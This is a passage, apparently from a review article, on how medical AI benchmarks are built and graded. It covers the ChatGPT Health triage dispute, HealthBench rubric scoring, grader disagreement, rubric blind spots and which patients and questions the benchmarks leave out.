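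The answer format also affects smaller models in different ways. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to three open models. Having to choose a letter lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 71.7% to 55.0% but raised that of Gemma 3 12B from 71.7% to 81.7%, so a tester can't correct for the format by adding a fixed number of points. Most of the 4B model's loss disappeared when the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which triage level.

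Fraile Navarro and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. The classifier worked almost perfectly in both formats while the model was processing the case, but less well at the point where the model starts its answer, where for one model it was no better than guessing. They conclude that the format probably matters when the model selects its answer rather than when it processes the case. The evidence is only suggestive, because the classifier also got worse in free text, and altering the internal features most associated with the format changed at most two of 60 answers.

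### When "get seen today" counts as a miss

The dispute is mostly about the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how often responses to each vignette recommended going to the emergency room. Where there are two numbers, the two graders disagreed. ChatGPT Health's column covers all 16 conditions, and the other columns cover only the basic condition.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, free text | Six models, patient's wording, letter |
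|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKA with blood tests | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with test results | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

With the original wording and free text, the rate was 35%.

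In free text, the models typically answered that the man's symptoms looked like DKA and that he should check his glucose and ketones now. They also advised him to see someone today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The graders were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they scored this answer as C, "within 24–48 hours". The scale has no level between that and "now", so advice to be seen today had to count as one or the other. Every free-text answer scored as under-triage on these vignettes got a C.

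Whether this advice is good enough is partly a medical question. A physician on the replication team reviewed a small sample, chosen to include difficult cases, and rated 20 of 23 answers safe. The same physician didn't think the asthma patient needed the emergency room, but the three physicians in the original study did, and they had agreed closely with one another across all the vignettes. The original label is easier to defend in the version with test results, which show low oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide, a warning that the patient isn't breathing well enough. The other version has the same label without those results. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses, so the headline result depends heavily on whether the label is right.

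Whether conditional advice works also depends on what the patient does next. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" helps a patient who has a ketone meter and uses it. Some patients may not, since participants in the Oxford trial often failed to use what the chatbot had told them. It would therefore be too generous to count every conditional answer as a success, though treating them all as failures is too harsh.

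Such answers were common. By a rough keyword count, 60% of the six models' free-text answers made going to hospital depend on missing information, and 37% included at least one question for the patient. Questions appeared in 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers and 17% of Claude Opus's. The original prompt had told ChatGPT Health not to wait for such information. The replication allowed questions but nobody answered them, so its graders scored an opening question as if it were the final advice.

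### What each side established

Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that the January 2026 version of ChatGPT Health repeatedly gave unsafe answers about a few specific patients when it had to choose a lettered option, and that its crisis banner was unreliable. They didn't establish how often it misses emergencies in general.

The replication showed that the same emergencies can produce very different under-triage rates in different formats, but not that the format caused ChatGPT Health's failures. The scoring of free text can't explain ChatGPT Health's 52% under-triage rate, because it chose the letters itself and nobody had to interpret its answers. When the six models answered the same prompts by choosing from the same letters, their under-triage rate was only 17%.

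This doesn't prove that ChatGPT Health was worse than the other models either. The replication team queried the models directly and had no access to the product, which adds its own instructions and safeguards and ran on a different model. The team also used only the basic version of each vignette. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of those four messages (25%), but four answers are far too few to compare with 17%. The replication also couldn't test the crisis banner, because it is part of the product.

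OpenAI's objection was similar to the one in the replication. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions, and that it was still available to only a limited number of users. The first point is a fair description of how people use a chatbot, but it doesn't show that a few more messages would have got the man with asthma to hospital.

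Ramaswamy and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to the replication, but they answered the same objections during peer review. When a reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely and then sorting the answers into levels, they replied that they had deliberately required a letter to make results reproducible and leave less to interpretation. Their concern about interpretation is reasonable, since the replication's two graders disagreed about 11.5% of the free-text answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues also acknowledge in the published article that a single letter can't capture the hedged advice a model might give in open conversation.

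They also argued that complete, tidy vignettes make the test easier, so performance with real users is unlikely to be better. That is plausible when users leave out important symptoms, as many did in the Oxford study. But the argument doesn't extend to the format, because the six models did slightly better with the patient's wording than with the original when both required a letter as the answer.

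### Later tests and how to separate the causes

Later triage tests have used other chatbots and made different choices about format. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (April 2026) still required a letter as the answer, but included every fact needed to choose it in each message. This removed one good reason for the chatbots to ask questions, though real patients rarely write such complete messages. The chatbots also rated their own confidence, which was high in 95.6% of the available ratings and in all 23 cases where they under-triaged an emergency. Ramaswamy and colleagues likewise found that ChatGPT Health's confidence didn't predict whether an answer was right, once they allowed for some vignettes being harder than others.

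*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* shows how much the scoring rule alone can matter. It tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on questions about breathing problems and collected 150 responses from each. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference triage level exactly in 77.3% of responses, but the same responses scored 88.7% when the researchers also accepted other levels they had approved in advance. The researchers put responses with no clear recommendation in a separate category rather than assigning them a level. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of responses, Gemini in 16% and Grok in 22%, but these rates are based on only 50 responses per model.

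A tester who wants to know why a triage score is low should therefore change the wording of the message, the output format and the scoring rule separately. The replication did this for the wording and the format, but it didn't isolate the scoring rule, because its letter answers and free-text answers came from separate runs, and a model may have given different advice in each. To isolate the scoring rule, a tester could grade the same free-text answers twice, once on the original scale and once on a scale with a "today" level.

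Conditional answers need to be tested with a follow-up exchange, which the replication team calls the most important missing experiment in this field. The tester writes the patient's replies in advance and scores the model's advice only after any follow-up questions have been answered. For example, if the model advises the man with diabetes to check his ketones, the tester replies that they are high and scores whether the model then sends him to hospital.

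## How free-text answers are graded

In the triage dispute, graders had to convert each free-text answer into one of four letters. A rubric instead divides grading into many small yes-or-no questions. The score then depends less on the grader's overall impression and more on which questions the physicians wrote, how they worded them, and whether the grader answers them correctly.

### Points and penalties in HealthBench

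OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and its 5,000 conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 unique grading criteria. About 39% concern completeness, 33% concern accuracy, and the rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

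The official grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. It judges one criterion at a time, and the score for the conversation is

score = points for all criteria met ÷ total positive points available

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public re-implementation of the test, illustrates this with a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles. Reply A comes from that example, and reply B is an invented, worse reply.

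| Criterion | Points if met | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Explains how to monitor her safety | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Tells her to consult her doctor about the dose | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 22 ÷ 22 = 1.00 | 8 ÷ 22 = 0.36 |

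Penalties reduce the points earned but not the points available, so a reply can score below zero. A reply that met only the fourth criterion and made something up would get −4 ÷ 22, or −0.18. The benchmark averages the scores of all the conversations and sets a negative average to zero.

OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 on HealthBench in 2025. That average could come from replies that all leave out some useful explanation, or from mostly excellent replies and a few harmful ones, so it doesn't mean that 60% of replies were good enough. The score also partly measures skill at writing chat-style answers. Physicians working without AI scored 0.13, and OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in this style.

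### The worst of several attempts

HealthBench's worst-of-k measure puts a number on the worst-case score over repeated attempts. The tester collects *n* replies to the same conversation and scores each one. Worst-of-k is the lowest score one would expect to find among *k* of those replies chosen at random. If *s*₁ is the lowest of the *n* scores and *s*ₙ the highest, then

worst-of-k = Σ *s*ᵢ × C(n − i, k − 1) ÷ C(n, k)

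where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The formula works because *s*ᵢ is the lowest score in a group whenever the group's other members all come from the *n* − *i* replies ranked above it.

Suppose five replies score 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.66, which is also the worst-of-1. The worst-of-2 is 0.49, the worst-of-3 is 0.35 and the worst-of-5 is 0.10. The tester then averages the results over all conversations.

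*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied this measure to 60 cases with ten replies each. At *k* = 10, the score of MedGPT, a medical model, was about a third lower than its average. The scores of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B were about two-thirds lower, and Claude 3.7 scored below 0.1. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results mainly show how far a worst-case score can fall below an average. The gap also depends on *k*, so two models' worst-case scores are comparable only for the same number of attempts.

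### "At least one of" and "all of"

Some criteria combine several requirements. Suppose a criterion worth 8 points lists four warning signs that should send a patient to hospital, and a reply mentions two of them. The points the reply earns depend on how the physician introduced the list.

| Wording of the criterion | Points as written | Points after splitting into four 2-point criteria |
|---|---|---|
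| "Mentions at least one of the following" | 8 | 4 |
| "Mentions all of the following" | 0 | 4 |

In September 2026, Dixit and Hosseini measured how much this matters with a method they call split-and-regrade. They replaced each combined criterion worth *P* points with *N* separate criteria worth *P* ÷ *N* each. The same grader then rescored the same replies, with the other criteria unchanged. If the wording of the list was affecting scores, splitting "at least one of" criteria should lower them and splitting "all of" criteria should raise them, whereas a grader that had become stricter would lower both.

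The scores moved as predicted. In the HealthBench Professional conversations with such criteria, splitting "at least one of" lists lowered the average score by 8.4 points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote and graded the replies. The drop was 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded the same replies, so the size of the effect also depends heavily on the grader. Splitting "all of" lists raised scores by 18.9 points.

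Across the whole benchmark the effects were much smaller, because many conversations have no "at least one of" or "all of" criteria. Splitting the first kind lowered scores by 3.1 to 6.0 points, and splitting the second raised them by 2.7. Dixit and Hosseini also split both kinds at once for six models and had two other graders score all six. Scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, but the ranking did not change. When they added a seventh model and used a smaller set of conversations, two models only 0.3 points apart swapped places under one grader. This problem therefore seems to affect rankings only when models are nearly tied.

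Splitting a penalty, by contrast, can raise a score. If a criterion takes away 8 points for making at least one of four mistakes, a reply with one mistake loses all 8 points before the split but only 2 after it. Over half of the "at least one of" criteria in MentalHealthBench are penalties, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional, and splitting the criteria in MentalHealthBench raised most models' scores slightly.

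These shifts show that the scoring rule affects the results, but not that the original rule was wrong. In the table above, the two wordings give the same score after the split, so the new rubric no longer distinguishes a list of alternatives from a checklist, a difference the physician may have intended. If a criterion asks for "at least one of" ibuprofen and naproxen, a reply that recommends one has fully answered the question, and a reply that recommends taking both together is worse. A person with a severe allergic reaction, however, needs both adrenaline and an ambulance, so a reply that mentions only one may not deserve half the points.

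Dixit and Hosseini agree that clinicians would have to decide which scoring better reflects the quality of a reply, but they still advise benchmark authors to write combined requirements as separate items. This is good advice when each item on a checklist has some value by itself, but it would be a mistake for a list of alternatives.

They also had language models look for other faults. GPT-5.4 judged that 65% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional were too rigid or graded the wrong thing. This figure is hard to trust because the five models they used disagreed widely about which criteria were faulty. Combined requirements were the only fault they tested for an effect on scores.

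### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric can also miss a serious error because nobody wrote a criterion for it. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested this by inserting mistakes into replies. It calls these mistakes hallucinations, a word that usually means convincing but false statements, but its 13 types also include leaving out a necessary step and failing to ask for more information.

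OpenAI's o3 wrote the original replies, including those to 500 HealthBench questions. Another model, which did not see the rubric, then added one mistake, such as a wrong dose, to a copy of each reply and left the rest unchanged. Automatic checks confirmed that the mistake was present and that the text still read naturally. The same grader then scored both versions.

On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark, LiveMedBench, the most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues average the results across pairs, counting each pair as 1 if the original scores higher, 0.5 if the two tie and 0 if the version with the mistake scores higher. Random scoring would average 0.5. HealthBench had the highest average, 0.599, meaning the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. It has about two criteria per question,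 compared with more than 11 in HealthBench, so it is less likely to have one that concerns the changed fact.

Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and physiotherapists, assessed the mistakes added in 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of the reviews, they said the mistake could change the diagnosis or treatment. They disagreed most about four types, including overconfidence and over-triage, so an unchanged score may sometimes be reasonable. However, they agreed that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds could change care, and these were among the mistakes that the rubrics detected least well.

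Ties were still the most common result when two other graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, scored 2,039 of the HealthBench pairs. In a separate experiment with rubrics written to check specific facts, removing the fact-checking criteria increased the share of ties on difficult cases from 3.6% to 39%. The main weakness is therefore in what the rubrics cover.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding a criterion for each known type of mistake detected 91% of fabricated evidence but only 62% of treatment errors. The grader also often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. Checking each claim in a reply against search results found about 78% of the added mistakes in 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, but it also flagged something in 55% of the original replies. Nobody checked how many of those flags were correct, and o3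 may well have made some mistakes of its own.

These gaps can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a patient misspells a drug's name and the model gives the dose for a different drug. If the rubric has no criterion about the dose, this reply may get the same score as the reply to the correctly spelled question, and the tester will conclude that the misspelling made no difference.

### How well graders agree

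OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with physicians' decisions on 60,896 examples. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results, reporting that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of the benchmark's seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third of physicians.

That standard is lower than it may sound, because physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items. Their scores for whole conversations differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where a perfect reply gets 1. Every model the researchers considered as a grader was stricter than the final labels, in which the physicians' disagreements had been resolved.

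Agreement was much higher in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), where GPT-5.4 mini and trained annotators agreed on 95% of 3,864 rubric items. All the replies came from one model, GLM-5, so the result may not hold for replies written in a different style. Raw agreement can also be high by chance when most verdicts are the same.

Graders differ more in how strict they are than in how they rank models. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) had two graders score the same replies from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to 500 HealthBench conversations. GPT-4.1 gave the replies 0.247 and GPT-4.1 mini gave them 0.420. Ren and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks may be unreliable as objective measures of medical reasoning. That is a fair warning about absolute scores, but a test of one model's replies can't show whether the choice of grader also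 changes rankings.

In *HealthBench-Psych*, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each graded 20 models and produced almost identical rankings. Gemini's scores averaged about 11 to 12 points higher than the other two graders'. Once the researchers corrected for differences in strictness, none of the three graders clearly favoured models from its own company.

Yang and colleagues checked whether changing the grader would alter their conclusion that adding general quality criteria to the prompt improves GPT-5's replies. GPT-4.1 and o3 both gave higher scores to the replies written with the criteria in all five of HealthBench's categories. The score for awareness of context, for example, rose from 0.225 to 0.497 with GPT-4.1 as the grader and from 0.223 to 0.491 with o3. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on GPT-4.1 alone. But OpenAI made both graders and the model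 that wrote the replies, so the comparison among three companies in *HealthBench-Psych* is a stronger test.

Graders agree less when they are asked a vaguer question. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) asked five open models to rate 2,849 answers from 0 to 1 on seven types of harm, such as misinformation and loss of privacy. Gemma 3's average rating was more than twice Ministral's. Yet their ratings were the most closely correlated of any pair, at 0.53, so they agreed somewhat about which answers were worse but disagreed about how bad they were. Ministral had written all the answers, which may partly explain its lower ratings. No physicians rated the answers, so the study can't show which grader was most accurate.

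*WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, found a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 labelled each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and agreed only 52% of the time. But they ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Random disagreements about single answers mostly cancel out in an average over many answers, but not when a tester wants to know whether one patient's advice changed.

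A grader's strictness can vary from task to task, so a tester can't correct for it by adjusting every score by the same amount. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude was the harshest of three graders on difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, giving an average score of 71% compared with physicians' 88%, but the most lenient on emergency cases from a Boston hospital. A model could therefore appear worse at one task than another because the grader was stricter on that task.

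Changing the grader can also shrink the gap between strong and weak models. OpenAI's published HealthBench scores are 0.60 for o3 and 0.16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, Inspect Evals got about 0.51 and 0.22. The o3 result comes from only 250 conversations, but the margin of error for a sample of that size is about 0.04, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

### How grading errors imitate fragility

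In a robustness test, the grader judges two replies to versions of the same case, and an error on either one can look like a change in the model's advice. Take the criterion "tells the user to call an ambulance". Let *f* be the true share of cases in which rewording the patient's message changes whether the reply meets it, and let *e* be the chance that the grader gets any one verdict wrong. If the errors are independent, then

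observed flip rate = f + (1 − 2f) × 2e(1 − e)

If the true flip rate is 5% and the grader is wrong 10% of the time, the observed flip rate is about 21%, and grader error accounts for about three-quarters of it. With the same grader, a model that never changed its advice would still appear to change it in 18% of cases.

Worst-of-k scores have the same problem because they use only the lowest score, even if it was a grading mistake. If a model gives ten equally good replies and the grader wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, the chance that at least one will fail is 40%.

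Having the grader score the same stored reply several times measures how much its verdicts vary by chance, but misses errors it makes consistently. For instance, a grader might accept "diuretic" and reject "water pill". A model that uses plainer words when the patient does would then score lower for patients, even though its advice is the same. A tester can detect this by rewording the model's reply without changing its meaning and checking whether the verdict changes.

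Some reassuring evidence suggests that graders respond to meaning. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sharma in which negating sentences in a reply changed HealthBench scores a lot, while adding irrelevant text changed them much less.

Testers should also use the same version of the same grader throughout. If one team uses GPT-4.1 to grade a chatbot's answers to doctors and another uses GPT-4.1 mini to grade its answers to patients, the 17-point difference that Ren and colleagues found could easily be larger than any real difference in how well the chatbot answers the two groups.

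### Blinded checks by clinicians

The best way to measure how much of a score difference comes from the grader is to have clinicians mark a sample of the same replies. They should not know which model wrote a reply, what the grader decided, or whether the patient's message was the original or a rewrite. They need to read the message to judge the reply, so each clinician should see only one version of a case to prevent them from comparing the two.

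The sample has to include replies whose scores didn't change, because many of the mistakes in *When Rubrics Fail* were in pairs with equal scores. *HealthBench-Psych* took a similar precaution when choosing its conversations. The researchers mixed 150 conversations that a language model had rejected with those it had selected or labeled uncertain, and didn't tell the clinicians which were which. The clinicians decided that nine of the 150 belonged in the benchmark, which led to a second search for others that the model had missed.

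Physicians often disagree, so one clinician's opinion isn't a reliable answer key. Two clinicians should grade each answer independently, and a third can settle any differences. The graders should also note any dangerous error that the rubric doesn't cover.

*AI Consilium* (2026) argues that testers should compare a model grader with physicians on each criterion separately, because a grader can be reliable on some and poor on others. In *WHBench*, for example, the two graders agreed fairly well on whether an answer followed instructions but poorly on how well it expressed uncertainty, a difference that an overall agreement rate would hide.

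Robustness tests also need a separate grading error rate for each condition. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 5% of criteria in replies to doctors and 15% in replies to patients. Up to 10 points of the apparent gap between doctors and patients could come from grading. If the error rate is around 10% and clinicians check 100 independent verdicts per group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' error rates is about 8 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take nearly 770 verdicts per group, so a team with few clinicians may do better to check only the criteria where a mistake could seriously harm someone, such as emergency advice and drug doses.

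## Which patients and problems the benchmarks leave out

Careful grading can't make up for cases missing from a benchmark, or correct a score that is too high because the model memorized the test answers during training.

### What six benchmarks contain

In April 2026, Rajkomar and colleagues at Apple counted the kinds of questions in six public benchmarks. They started with 20,034 questions, removed 1,327 that appeared to come from health professionals, and labelled the other 18,707 on 16 features.

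| Source | Questions | Children | Aged 65+ | Managing a condition | Lab results | Suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions (HealthSearchQA, MashQA) | 6,663 | 247 | 15 | 182 | 1 | 2 |
| Forum posts (MedRedQA) | 5,081 | 570 | 117 | 558 | 898 | 62 |
| Conversations (HealthBench) | 3,692 | 373 | 70 | 297 | 82 | 9 |
| Wearable data (two Google Fitbit sets) | 3,271 | 0 | 659 | 0 | 0 | |
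| All | 18,707 | 6.4% | 4.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 0.4% |

Less than 11% of the questions concern children or people aged 65 or over, and less than 0.7% concern suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Malaria appears in 39 questions and tuberculosis in 25, although together the two diseases kill more than 1.8 million people a year.

Rajkomar and colleagues compare some of these shares with the reasons people visit doctors' offices in the United States. Chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits, but only 5.5% of the questions are about managing a condition. Preventive care accounts for 23% of visits and 2.7% of questions. New problems account for about 24% of both.

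The total understates the gap for older adults. About three-quarters of the questions about them come from the Fitbit sets, which cover only sleep and fitness. These 659 questions describe only 189 cases, because each sleep case became three questions and each fitness case five. In the other four benchmarks, 202 of 15,436 questions (1.3%) are about someone aged 65 or over. The benchmarks therefore give very little evidence of how a model would advise an 80-year-old who takes six medicines.

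Rajkomar and colleagues describe the remaining 89% of questions as about a "standard adult", but this group includes questions that mention no age. A typical HealthSearchQA question is seven words long. "What causes gout?" has much the same answer for a 40-year-old and a 70-year-old, so a missing age is often harmless. It matters more for questions about drug doses, for example.

### How the questions got their labels

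The researchers used GPT-5.2 with fixed definitions to label most of the questions, and simple rules to label the Fitbit data. The rules marked all 1,750 fitness questions as involving obesity and breathing disorders, so the researchers discarded the rules' labels for medical conditions.

To check GPT-5.2's labels, the researchers gave the HealthBench questions and the same instructions to Claude Opus 4.5. The two models agreed on 90.0% of labels on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.77. Agreement was 98.6% for age group but about 83% for the type of medical data in a question, such as lab results.

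Two physicians then reviewed 80 HealthBench questions, including 40 on which the models had disagreed, and judged about 97% of GPT-5.2's labels reasonable. That is an easier standard than choosing the same label independently. They checked only the labels for risk, topic and the user's aim, not those for age or lab results. No physician checked any of the forum posts, which contain 898 of the 981 questions with lab results.

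The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain the largest gaps. Even if GPT-5.2 had missed half of the questions about suicidal thoughts, their true share would still be below 1%.

### How a gap moves the score

Because a benchmark score is a weighted average, giving a group of questions a more realistic share can change it. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on chronic care and 90% of the time on everything else. (Both accuracies are invented.)

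| Share of chronic care | Calculation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5%, as in the benchmarks | 0.055 × 70 + 0.945 × 90 | 88.9% |
| 39%, as in office visits | 0.39 × 70 + 0.61 × 90 | 82.2% |

The score drops by 6.7 points, which is the change in share (33.5 points) multiplied by the difference in accuracy (20 points). It wouldn't change if the model were equally good at both kinds of question, and it would rise if the model were better at chronic care.

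Reweighting also makes the score less precise. A benchmark of 1,000 questions with this mix would have 55 on chronic care, and the score on those questions alone would have a margin of error of about 12 points. If those 55 answers made up 39% of the overall score, its margin of error would rise from about 2 points to 5.

When a benchmark has no questions from a group, a tester can only calculate limits. If a share *m* of real use is untested and accuracy on the rest is *a*, then

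(1 − m)a ≤ overall accuracy ≤ (1 − m)a + m

The lower limit assumes the model gets every untested case wrong, and the upper limit assumes it gets every one right. With *m* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.9, overall accuracy lies between 72% and 92%.

The gap between the limits always equals the untested share, so adding questions of the kinds already covered doesn't narrow it. A second model with 85% accuracy on the tested cases would have limits of 68% and 88%. The first model's 5-point lead therefore doesn't establish which model would be better in use.

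A modest number of new cases would help much more. Suppose the tester collects 100 independent cases from the missing group and the first model gets 80 right. The margin of error for that group is about 8 points. Because the group makes up only a fifth of use, that error adds less than 2 points of uncertainty to an overall estimate of 88%.

### What people ask chatbots

The 39% comes from CDC's *Characteristics of Office-based Physician Visits, 2018* (2021), a report on a US government survey. Office visits may be the wrong comparison for a chatbot, because doctors ask people with chronic conditions to come back regularly, and people can ask a chatbot how a drug works without an appointment.

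Chronic conditions also account for a larger share of visits among older patients. In an earlier round of the survey, reported in CDC's *Characteristics of Office-based Physician Visits, 2016*, they were the main reason for 51% of visits by people aged 65 and over, 37% by those aged 18 to 64, and 17% by children. Chatbot users are younger than patients in doctors' offices, so they probably ask fewer questions about chronic conditions.

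Logs of real conversations are a better guide. The table compares the benchmarks with the Copilot conversations from January 2026 that Costa-Gomes and colleagues sorted, and with the ChatGPT histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The benchmark column combines some of Rajkomar and colleagues' categories to roughly match those used for the logs.

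| Type of question | Six benchmarks | Copilot | ChatGPT, four countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| General health information | 29.3% | 40.7% | 28.3–48.9% |
| Symptoms and test results | 29.0% | 10.9% | 15.1–17.6% |
| Conditions, medicines and ongoing care | 14.5% | 8.0% | 12.1–15.7% |
| Fitness and lifestyle | 20.8% | 9.0% | 16.8% in India, 17.6% in Pakistan |
| Medical letters, forms and notes | 0.4% | 9.8% | |

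The shortage of chronic care largely disappears in this comparison, partly because Rajkomar and colleagues count questions about medicines separately, while both logs group them with questions about conditions. If chronic care made up 8.0% to 15.7% of the invented example, overall accuracy would be between 88.4% and 86.9%, a drop of at most 2 points instead of 6.7.

Paperwork is the clearest gap that the office-visit comparison doesn't show. It makes up nearly a tenth of Copilot's health conversations but is almost absent from the benchmarks. The right mix of tasks also depends on the product. Paperwork is among the most common health uses of Copilot on desktop computers but is rare on phones, where questions about symptoms are second only to requests for general information.

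The evidence is mixed on whether the benchmarks include enough questions about lab results. Explaining lab or imaging results accounts for 12.8% of Copilot's symptom questions, or about 1.4% of all its health conversations. In the benchmarks, 3.5% of questions are requests to interpret a test. By this measure the benchmarks include enough of these questions, although some of Copilot's general questions may also be about a user's own results. In the Pew survey, 20% of US adults had used a chatbot to understand lab results, but this is a share of people rather than of questions, and each person may do so only once or twice a year.

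A bigger problem is that patients can paste in a whole report, but only 17 of the 3,692 HealthBench questions contain text copied directly from a medical record. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) describes one way to write more of these questions. The researchers turned recurring themes from health questions in Google's Gemini app into templates, such as whether a medicine is safe with a particular condition. A model then filled in the blanks from patients' records. The topics are realistic, but the questions may be tidier than what patients type.

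In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 real health conversations across 21 specialties from public datasets. Users often left out relevant facts or asked leading questions that could encourage a model to agree with them.

Logs also have limits. When it was unclear whether a Copilot question was personal, the classifier chose the general category, so "what are the side effects of metformin" counted as general information even if someone with diabetes asked it. January may also have more fitness questions than other months because of New Year's resolutions. The ChatGPT users were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site and don't represent their countries.

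A question can also be important even if few people ask it. A benchmark that copied the logs exactly might contain too few suicidal users to show whether the model responds to them safely.

### Missing evidence and worse performance

Rajkomar and colleagues counted questions and scored no answers, so they don't show that models do worse on the questions the benchmarks leave out. They say their claim is about missing evidence. They compare this with clinical trials, which have to report who took part even if nobody has shown that the treatment works less well for other people.

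That argument is reasonable, but the claim that benchmarks provide no evidence at all about these categories goes too far. HealthBench has 373 questions about children and 297 about managing a condition. Testers could learn something by reporting a separate score for each group, with a margin of error of roughly 4 or 5 points. Nine questions about suicidal thoughts are too few for a useful separate score, although MentalHealthBench has since added many more conversations about mental health.

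In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, questions about conditions and ongoing care had the highest share of high-risk answers in all four countries. If that pattern holds for current models, a benchmark with too few of these questions would make a chatbot look safer than it is.

The same data cast doubt on whether better benchmark scores lead to safer answers in use. The share of high-risk conversations rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in every country, even after the researchers adjusted for question type. HealthBench scores improved greatly over roughly the same period. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 in India and Nigeria, but that result is based on few conversations.

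People may also have begun asking ChatGPT riskier questions as they came to trust it, and the researchers can't fully separate the effects of the model from those of the period in which people used it. In Transluce's tests on mental health crises, by contrast, newer models were much safer. These results don't show that ChatGPT's health advice has become worse in general.

The evidence about medical specialties is weaker. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that models did better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine than in dentistry, paediatric surgery and allergy. They suggest that models have seen less text about the specialties where they do worse. But the 2,756 cases cover 38 specialties, an average of about 73 each, and the less common specialties have fewer.

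### Questions the model has already seen

Most benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. This contamination raises the model's score without making it better with new patients. One sign of it is that models could partly reconstruct some exam questions from their answer options.

LiveMedBench is designed to avoid this problem by adding new cases every week. The cases come from four online medical communities, in English and Chinese, where verified physicians answer questions. The February 2026 version has cases from January 2023 onwards. A small language model turned each physician's advice into a rubric, and GPT-4.1 graded the models' answers. GPT-5.2, which is now out of date, scored highest of the 38 models, at 39.2%.

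Yan and colleagues compared each model's score on all the cases with its score on cases published after its training cutoff, or after its release date if the developer hadn't disclosed the cutoff. Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on the later cases. The largest drop was 3.99 points, for Kimi-K2.

This comparison makes any difference between old and new cases look smaller than it is, because the full set also includes the new ones. If *q* is the share of cases that are new to the model, then

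old score − new score = (full score − new score) ÷ (1 − q)

If half of the cases were new to Kimi-K2, for example, its score would be about 8 points lower on new cases than on old ones.

However, the newer cases may be harder. All the models answered cases from the same collection, so a few difficult months could lower almost every model's score. The 32 drops are therefore much weaker evidence than 32 independent results. A better test would compare models on cases from the same month. If memory explains the drop, models trained before that month should do worse, relative to their usual scores, than models trained after it.

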